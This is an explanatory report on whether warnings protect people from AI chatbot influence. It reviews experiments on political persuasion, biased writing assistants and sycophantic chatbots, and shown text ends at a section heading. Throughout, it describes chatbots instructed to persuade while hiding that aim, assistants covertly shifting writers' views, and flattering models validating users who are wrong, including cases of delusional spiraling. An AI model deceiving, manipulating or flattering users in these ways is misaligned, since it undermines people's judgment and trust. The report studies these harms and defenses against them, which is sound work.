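In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which researchers still use to explain such results. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' aims and tactics and use to cope with them. When people recognize a tactic, they respond to it differently. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) gives the example of a telephone salesperson whose overly friendly greeting can make the listener wary of the pitch. A warning helps people recognize a tactic they might otherwise have missed, so it should do little if it only tells them what they already know.

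Psychologists have offered two main explanations for how warnings produce resistance. The first is that people use the warning to prepare. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1977 that people who expected an argument against their position on an issue that mattered to them began thinking of objections, and of reasons for their own view, before hearing the argument. The second is reactance, in which people resent an attempt to restrict their freedom to hold an opinion and stick to their view without thinking much about the issue.

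Wood and Quinn pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses. In one, which covered attitudes measured after the persuasive message, warnings produced resistance. An earlier analysis of 12 studies, which they cite, put the average correlation between warning and resistance at 0.18, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.37. The other covered attitudes measured after the warning but before the message. On topics that people cared little about, a warning moved them *toward* the position they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance so that they wouldn't feel gullible for being persuaded by the message. In some experiments, people went back to their original opinion when the researchers canceled the message.

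People may also ignore a warning because they think it applies to somebody else. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) concluded that training in resistance works when people see that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that they personally could fall for it. Participants resisted most after a procedure that dispelled their belief in their own invulnerability. The warnings about AI described below address only the first of these conditions. A chatbot could easily demonstrate someone's vulnerability by changing their mind about a minor issue and then showing them their ratings from before and after, but neither of the 2026 papers tested this.

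### How strongly chatbots persuade

Warnings have to reduce an effect that is large by the standards of political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

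Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a chatbot raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, a 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

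Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a short video campaign advertisement raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, too many for fact-checking to be a realistic defense. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". A warning about the chatbot's aims is attractive partly because people can act on it without sorting true claims from false ones.

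Open persuasion is also the kind most worth warning about, at least in politics. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of covert arguing. They conclude that a company has to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect.

### Disclosing the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared learning that a chatbot is an AI system with learning what it is trying to do. They recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each person one of 60 policy proposals, chosen because chatbots had been good at changing people's minds about them in earlier research. Participants rated the proposal, exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again.

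The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-5.6, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal. All participants learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the control group had some reason to expect a sales pitch. The researchers varied only what the survey page showed:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
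- The second group first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The third group saw the same card with more text. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and explained that it had orders not to admit that it was persuading them. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion."

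The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt to the group. The table shows the average change in attitude, the share of people who openly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, and ratings on seven-point scales. The ratings are the researchers' estimates for a person who started neutral on the policy.

| | No label | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
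|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Persuasion knowledge | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Felt manipulated | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |

Disclosing the aim and instructions cut the chatbot's effect in half, with a margin of error from about a third to almost three-quarters. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues. About a fifth of the people who saw the full card did not remember the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.6 points, or about two-thirds, among those who took it in, assuming the card did nothing for the others.

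People seem to have resisted by arguing rather than by getting annoyed. They were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws, and thought of more contrary information, while their anger ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. These results fit Petty and Cacioppo's account better than they fit reactance. But the questions about these responses came after the attitude questions, so we can't tell whether the counterarguing caused the resistance.

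Participants who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit that it did. Wood and Quinn's work on gullibility makes this a serious possibility, and the experiment relied on people's own ratings. But reluctance is harder to reconcile with the doubling in open disagreement, which happened during the conversation, before anyone gave a second rating. People who saw the full card also stayed in the chat slightly longer than the control group, so they were not protected simply by leaving early.

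### Why "this is AI" does nothing

The AI label had no measurable effect on persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their data ruled out anything larger. People did notice the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it.

An AI label in a chat window adds little, because most people already know they are talking to an AI. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% of the unlabeled group said an AI chatbot. Almost three in ten of them falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

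But the label also fails when it gives people new information. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers saw a label saying the author was an expert AI model, others saw one saying it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Of the readers without a label, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI system had, and the others weren't sure. About 95% of the people who got the AI label believed it. The arguments still moved opinions by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

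The better explanation is that readers who see an "AI" label learn that software wrote the argument, but not which way it leans or who wanted it written. In the persuasion knowledge model, people become more critical when they recognize an aim or a tactic, and the label reveals neither. Readers might even take the software for a neutral expert, and the wording "expert AI model" may have encouraged that.

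Results vary between experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which arguments labeled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than the same arguments labeled as human. In another, people thought an adviser was less competent once they knew it was an AI system, but were just as willing to use its advice. A label could trigger a general prejudice that some people may have against AI authors. That prejudice would be poor protection, because it would apply equally to good and bad arguments and would probably weaken as people got used to AI.

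Labels may still be useful where people can't tell what they are dealing with, such as in a social media feed full of invented people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their conclusion to chatbots. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to AI.

### A general warning

The full card quotes the chatbot's instructions, so only someone who knows them can write it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that anyone could give. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It did not mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

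In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some participants in the second experiment also got a warning that named the position the chatbot was instructed to promote.

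Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. Naming the chatbot's position had no detectable extra benefit, although the second experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

The warning reduced the average change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, much less than in the British experiment. Without a warning the average change was 8.4 points, so by this calculation the reduction was a quarter rather than half. The two fractions presumably differ because they weight the topics differently, and opinions on some topics barely moved even without a warning. "Half" is therefore less exact than it sounds, and it could also underestimate how much persuasion the warning prevented. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Since the chatbot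 usually argued against their first answer, some of the movement toward its position would have happened anyway, and a warning can't prevent that part.

The result is encouraging because the lesson was short and general. Puppart and Aru's longer lesson brought no clear benefit, but their students had to work out which answers were wrong. Orchinik and Rand's participants could protect themselves by giving less weight to everything the chatbot said. That is sensible when a chatbot is arguing for one side of a contested political question, but it is a poor way to solve math problems.

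### Warned shoppers

The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference, is the main evidence against warnings. The measured benefit was 5.7 percentage points. The true benefit could be larger, but judging by the reported margins of error, it is unlikely to be more than about 13 points, or a third of the chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search page. The comparison is somewhat weaker than a single randomized trial because the researchers recruited the warned and unwarned shoppers a few weeks apart.

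Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. After the experiment, the researchers revealed its full purpose and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among both warned and unwarned shoppers. This gives the explanation some support, because it suggests that the warned shoppers were also learning something new.

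Shoppers also had much less to defend. People who talk about the death penalty usually arrive with an opinion and some reasons for it. Few people have a settled preference between two unfamiliar novels, so a warning gives them no opinion to defend. The chatbot's success was most closely associated with adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way, which left shoppers few claims to argue against. They would have had to notice the lack of enthusiasm instead.

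This explanation of why the results differ is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their stakes, warnings and chatbots. If it is right, warnings will protect opinions better than tastes.

### What the warnings leave

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who had just read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points toward its position. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved people who had received no warning by 6.9 points. The comparison is rough because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people were easy to persuade. Still, a campaign might lose little persuasive effect by replacing its canvassers with a chatbot, even if it had to disclose everything.

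The warnings were also ideally timed. In both papers people read them right before the conversation, and in the British experiment a banner reminded them throughout. The older research has the same limitation, since Wood and Quinn included only warnings that came within 15 minutes of the message. These studies therefore can't show whether a warning would still help two months later. The booster experiment by Maertens and colleagues is not encouraging, since repeating only the warning a week or so after a training video added almost nothing to people's resistance at 29 days. A permanent banner would keep people from forgetting the warning, but people learn to ignore things that are always on the screen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repeated exposure.

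Neither team checked people's attitudes again later. The warned participants may have stayed less persuaded, or they may have gradually become more persuaded if they remembered the chatbot's facts for longer than they remembered the warning.

In the British experiment, the researchers wrote the instructions and quoted them honestly, but a real campaign giving its own warning would have good reasons not to be honest. People who saw the full card resisted the chatbot, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable, and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

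Hiding the aim can also make a chatbot less persuasive, though a campaign might well accept that. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal what it was doing, the share of people choosing a sponsored book dropped from 61% to 41%, because the chatbot flattered the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. That was still almost twice the share among people who used the search page, and only 15% of the shoppers reported any bias. The general warning is more useful against a deployer that hides its aim. A school, a newspaper or a web browser could deliver it without the campaign's cooperation, but it would be unclear which chatbots to warn people about.

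### Discounting good arguments

A warning that people apply to every chatbot could lead them to dismiss useful information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the chatbot's 12,681 claims with an automated procedure, which rated 95.7% of them as accurate. The disclosure therefore halved the influence of mostly true statements. Giving such statements less weight can be reasonable, because an advocate can mislead with true facts by leaving out the inconvenient ones. But the same result would appear if people had just become more stubborn.

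A study would need a second chatbot, one that gave a balanced account or argued for something well established, to show whether a warning improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. More discerning people would discount the one-sided chatbot but still listen to the second, while people who were only more suspicious would discount both. Neither paper included this test, and Orchinik and Rand name persuasion for good causes as a question for future work. The test matters because people also use persuasive chatbots to talk others out of conspiracy theories and to reduce skepticism about science.

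In Orchinik and Rand's study, the warning lowered people's overall trust in generative AI by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. That difference could easily be chance, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely given the data. This is reassuring, because one short warning evidently doesn't turn people against AI. But people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular chatbot that is right, so the result is little evidence of how well they judge what a chatbot tells them in a conversation.

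Disclosure would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. A health agency that openly stated its chatbot's purpose would presumably lose persuasive power and some goodwill, while a dishonest campaign that stated nothing would lose neither. General warnings avoid this by casting the same doubt on both.

All of these warnings also depend on someone having an aim to warn about. A company could publish every instruction behind a flattering chatbot, and users might find no mention of flattery, because the habit came from training on users' approval. The card shown to the British participants named the position the chatbot was promoting, but a card for this chatbot would have no such aim to name. The company could still warn users in general terms that the chatbot tends to flatter, but that warning would describe the chatbot's behavior rather than what somebody wants from the user.

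## Warnings that fail: flattery and co-writing

Two papers published in 2026 tested such warnings, one with a chatbot that flattered people and the other with a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. In both, the warnings had little or no detectable effect on what people ended up thinking.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing with such an assistant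 does not feel like being persuaded.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people about an AI writing assistant's bias. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports their two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes how the experiments worked in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

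In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without help. Another had a GPT-3.5 assistant that favored testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI system's arguments before writing without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, people who had the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had written without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't fully explain the assistant's influence.

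About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from others in ways that also affect their opinions. But it suggests that rejecting an assistant's suggestions offers little protection against its influence.

The second experiment included the warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and some weeks later had them write an essay about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The attitudes of people who used it moved toward its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and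 told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

Most participants did not notice the bias. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, about three-quarters found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Accounts of what the warnings said differ slightly. Scientific American describes a warning that the AI system might expose people to misinformation, while Naaman says in the same article that the team told people the system would be biased. Neither description mentions which way the suggestions leaned, or that somebody wanted to change the writer's mind. A writer looking for misinformation would probably have checked the suggestions for false statements, but a one-sided argument about fracking can be made without any false statements.

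Naaman's summary, "nothing helped", may be slightly too strong. The 1,097 participants included people who wrote without the assistant, people who used it without a warning, and two groups who learned about the bias at different times. So each warning was probably tested on a few hundred people at most. That is enough to detect a warning that removes the whole effect, but not one that removes a fifth of it.

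### What flattery does

Cheng and colleagues first measured the flattery that a warning would have to counter. The 11 leading AI models they tested endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

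The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to either endorse or disapprove of their behavior.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the conflict, after flattery |
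|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or an AI system | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

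In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. This was an early sign that lowering people's trust in a flatterer might not reduce its influence.

All three experiments compared flattery with criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

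### Three banners

Cheng and colleagues suggested that transparency cues or AI literacy programs, borrowing from inoculation research, might help users. Several of the same researchers then tested a simple version of this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict for eight rounds with a flattering chatbot built on GPT-4o. Everybody talked to the same chatbot. The only difference was a banner that stayed above the chat:

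- The control group had no banner.
- The second group's banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The fourth group's banner also stated that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Stating that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect, just as in the political experiments. The table gives standardized effect sizes for the other two banners. For comparison, the first column shows the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, roughly converted to the same units using that study's margins of error.

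| Outcome | Flattery instead of criticism | Banner about flattery | Banner about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | +0.63 | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

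Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot but not how much it influences them, and may create a false sense of protection. This matters if true, because legislators are considering warning labels like these. The evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

In absolute terms, the banners changed people's perceptions of the chatbot hardly more than their judgments. Both banners lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11, which counted as a real effect, while the banner about harms lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which did not. The gap appears only when these changes are compared with flattery's own effects. The banner about flattery undid roughly two-thirds of flattery's effect on trust in the chatbot's integrity, but only about an eighth of its effect on people's belief that they were right.

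The experiment also couldn't rule out small benefits. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but for belief in being right, the margins of error for both banners about flattery reach about 0.2, or around a third of flattery's effect. So these banners almost certainly did less than the warnings that halved political persuasion.

The result for willingness to repair the conflict is less certain. Flattery's total effect on willingness is only about 0.26, so a banner that halved that effect would have produced a change of 0.13. The margin of error for the banner about flattery reaches 0.17, so that banner could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it. The margin for the banner about harms reaches only 0.09, so that banner probably did not halve the effect.

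Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that warning labels also fail to prevent the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. So whether a conversation is about politics doesn't by itself determine whether a warning works.

### What it takes to undo an influence

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue that to undo an unwanted influence on their judgment, people must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgment accordingly. If any of these conditions is missing, people may leave the bias in place, correct too little or correct too much.

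The table shows which of these conditions the warnings supplied, including the two that worked against political persuasion.

| Warning | Awareness | Motivation | Direction and size | Ability to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased writing assistant | Yes, if people believed it | Little | Apparently neither | Limited once the essay was written |
| Flattery banner | Partly (it "may" happen) | Little | Direction | Limited, with no other view on offer |
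| Flattery banner with harms | Partly | Yes, in general terms | Direction | Limited, with no other view on offer |
| Card quoting the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Yes, by revealing a concealed aim | Direction | Good, by arguing back |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Partly (it "can" happen) | Yes, by mentioning manipulation | Neither, though the conversation made the direction obvious | Good, by arguing back |

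Two of the warnings worked even though none of them indicated how large the influence was, so people can evidently correct for part of an influence without knowing its size. Whether a warning gave the direction of the influence doesn't explain which ones worked either. The flattery banner stated that the chatbot would lean toward the user, and it still had very little effect.

Awareness is harder to judge. Participants in the writing experiments read that the assistant was biased and then saw suggestions that most people considered balanced, so they could reasonably have decided that the warning didn't apply to those suggestions. People warned about flattery may accept the warning but apply it to other users. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this possibility, which fits Sagarin and colleagues' finding that people resist persuasion better after learning that they personally can be fooled.

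Flattery is also pleasant, so people are less motivated to correct it. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot than the critical one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that giving people a choice of AI styles did not reduce their preference for sycophancy. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found little sign that users' choices push AI systems toward more distorting forms of sycophancy.

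The ability to adjust may be the most neglected condition. People can easily lower a rating on a survey, but to correct a judgment sensibly they need some idea of what they would otherwise have thought. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The chatbot in the banner experiment also had instructions not to suggest actions, such as an apology, unless the user asked about them. Someone who read the banner and dismissed every compliment would still not have heard the other side of the argument.

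### Why warnings work against some influences

There are at least four plausible reasons why warnings halved political persuasion but did so little against flattery and biased suggestions. They could all be partly true.

Both successful warnings mentioned that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate. The flattery banner described a habit, and the warnings about the writing assistant apparently described a defect. Perhaps people put up a defense only when they think somebody is trying to get something from them. This fits the persuasion knowledge model and explains all the results so far except the failed warning to book shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. So knowing about an intention may be necessary, but it can't be enough for every kind of choice.

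The successful warnings also described more than an intention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their card combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim, so they can't tell which of these made it effective. Orchinik and Rand warned about behavior as well as motives, mentioning that chatbots may emphasize one side of an issue.

**Opposing the user's view.** In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against almost everyone who had a clear opinion. People who discount such a chatbot can keep their opinion, which is easy and rather satisfying, while discounting a flattering chatbot means giving up some reassurance. On this account, warnings work when people already want to discount what the chatbot says.

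The British experiment is some evidence against this explanation. The chatbot always argued for the policy, so some participants already agreed with it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the card's effect depended on how much people supported the policy beforehand. But they seem to have tested this for anger and counterarguing rather than for attitude change, which weakens the evidence. The writing experiments also count against the explanation. On each topic the assistant favored one side whatever the writer thought, so it must have disagreed with many writers, and warning them still didn't help.

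People who write with an AI assistant end up with an essay that is partly the assistant's work but feels like their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that suggestions directed writers' attention to particular framings, and that writers then reworked the suggested text in their own tone and with their own experiences. Its evidence is not strictly causal. But if it is right, a warned writer would have to distrust their own argument, because by the end the assistant's message is no longer separate from it.

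In her interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci offers three explanations of how writing something could change the writer's attitudes. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the arguments they have just used easier to remember. Attitudes also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, which is a problem for the simpler explanation that accepting suggestions causes the shift. But these people may still have written a more one-sided essay after reading the suggestions, so Williams-Ceci's three explanations remain possible.

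This explanation works less well for flattery, since the chatbot in those experiments wrote its own replies. The cases are still similar in that people who describe a conflict to a chatbot choose the facts and supply the excuses. The chatbot then agrees with them, so they would have to discount their own view to discount its reply.

In the political experiments, people gave their opinion of a policy before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only after the conversation whether they had been in the right in a quarrel, so they couldn't measure whether any individual had changed their mind. That makes the results noisier. People also have more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in housing policy.

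The missing neutral condition makes this more serious. Suppose people start the chat thinking they were mostly right, and criticism changes their minds but flattery doesn't. Then most of the apparent effect of flattery comes from the absence of criticism. A banner could make people ignore the flattery completely, and they would still think they were mostly right because they wouldn't have heard the objection a more honest adviser would have raised.

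Some evidence suggests that flattery works this way. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used measurably sycophantic language, yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened that benefit. In politics, however, flattery may make attitudes more extreme and people more overconfident, as sycophantic AI did in earlier work by Rathje and colleagues that Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

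Differences in what the studies measured can't explain why the warnings failed with the writing assistant, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes to political issues before and after, much as the successful studies did.

Another explanation is that the flattery banners may have been too weak. With the British card, people's awareness that someone was trying to persuade them rose by 0.49, while neither flattery banner changed any perception of the chatbot by more than 0.18. The British participants read the card before they started chatting, whereas the banners sat above the conversation. A more forceful warning about flattery might do better. But how much a warning changes perceptions is a poor guide to how well it protects people, because Orchinik and Rand's warning halved persuasion without measurably reducing people's trust in generative AI.

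Recognizing an intention seems to be the best single explanation for why two of the warnings worked, because both pointed to an intention and neither of the others clearly did. It probably doesn't fully explain why the others failed. The writing assistant's influence mixed with the writer's own words, and much of flattery's influence may come from users not hearing objections. It isn't clear that a warning about intention would fix either problem.

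Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions. The flattery banner was visible throughout the conversation, so keeping a warning on screen isn't enough, but the banner also didn't point to any particular sentence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which participants talk for 7 to 10 turns with a chatbot that has a hidden aim, and half of them see notes that mark manipulative tactics as they occur. Such notes could make manipulation easier to recognize, but a flattering reply would be harder to mark if its main fault is what it leaves out.

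### Instructed bias as a stand-in for drift

These experiments tested steering, as this report defines it, not drift. The researchers told the writing assistant which side to take and the flattering chatbot to treat the user's behavior as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," though participants had no reason to see this as steering. The experiments still matter for drift because the influence they tested looked like ordinary help.

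The imitation seems fairly realistic for flattery. The flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a chatbot without special instructions much like two versions instructed to be sycophantic. An objective version was rated significantly lower for respect, averaging 3.66 against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Companies can therefore produce a chatbot that users experience as a flatterer without instructing it to flatter.

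The stand-in is weaker in other respects. A commercial writing assistant probably wouldn't favor one side of the fracking debate as consistently as the experimental one did. Each participant also had only one conversation or wrote only one essay with the assistant, while drift builds up over months. That gives a user more chances to notice a pattern but also more time to get used to it, and we can't tell from a failed warning in an eight-round chat which effect matters more.

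Researchers could also have truthfully warned these participants that someone had instructed the AI system to influence them. That warning would be false for a chatbot that became sycophantic as a by-product of training.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing studies differ in topic, warning, AI system and outcome all at once, so adding another study of the same kind would not settle much. A single experiment could vary the important features separately. Participants would all have a mild opinion about some policy, which leaves room for them to move in either direction, and the researchers would randomly assign three things:

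- The AI system either supports the participant's opinion or argues against it.
- It either makes its case in a chat or suggests phrases for an essay that the participant writes.
- The participant gets no warning, a warning that the system leans toward a named side, or a warning that somebody instructed it to move people toward that side.

This makes 12 groups. The last two warnings would be equally long and prominent, and both would name the direction, so only the intention would differ. Two more groups would chat or write with an AI system that took no side, providing the neutral comparison that the flattery experiments lack.

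Everybody would answer the same questions before and after, about what they think of the policy and how sure they are that they are right. They would also divide a small sum between two charities on opposite sides of the issue, since people may be reluctant to admit on a survey that something changed their mind. The explanations predict different results:

| If this explains the difference | Warnings should work |
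|---|---|
| Recognizing an intention | Whenever they mention the instruction, in every setting |
| Opposing the user's view | When the AI system argues against the participant, with either warning |
| Writing the words oneself | In the chat but not in the essay |
| Measuring a different outcome | For opinions of the policy but not for certainty, in every setting |

The experiment would need to be large because it would test whether a warning works better in one setting than in another. The margins of error in the British study imply that individual attitude changes had a standard deviation of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, about 500 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a warning that removes five points of influence in one setting and none in another. That comes to roughly 7,000 people in all, which is feasible, since researchers have already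 had nearly 77,000 people talk with persuasive chatbots.

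## What a perfectly rational, informed user could resist

A more pessimistic possibility is that the warnings about flattery failed because nobody can see through it from inside a conversation, however carefully they reason. Researchers can examine this with a mathematical model that replaces the real user with an ideal reasoner.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Torres and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, but they kept spiraling. The model helps show whether their suspicion should have been enough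 to protect them.

### A conversation in four steps

The model is about a single question with a true and a false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation then goes like this:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
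2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact favors the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks something to mention. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

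new odds on the falsehood = old odds × (chance of this reply if the falsehood were true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put it between 50% and 70% for leading models. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user grows more and more confident in the falsehood. They call the spiral catastrophic if she reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds.

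The bot only validates what the user said last. It has no view about vaccines and is not trying to convince her of anything, so a spiral in this model is a case of drift.

### What a validating reply is worth

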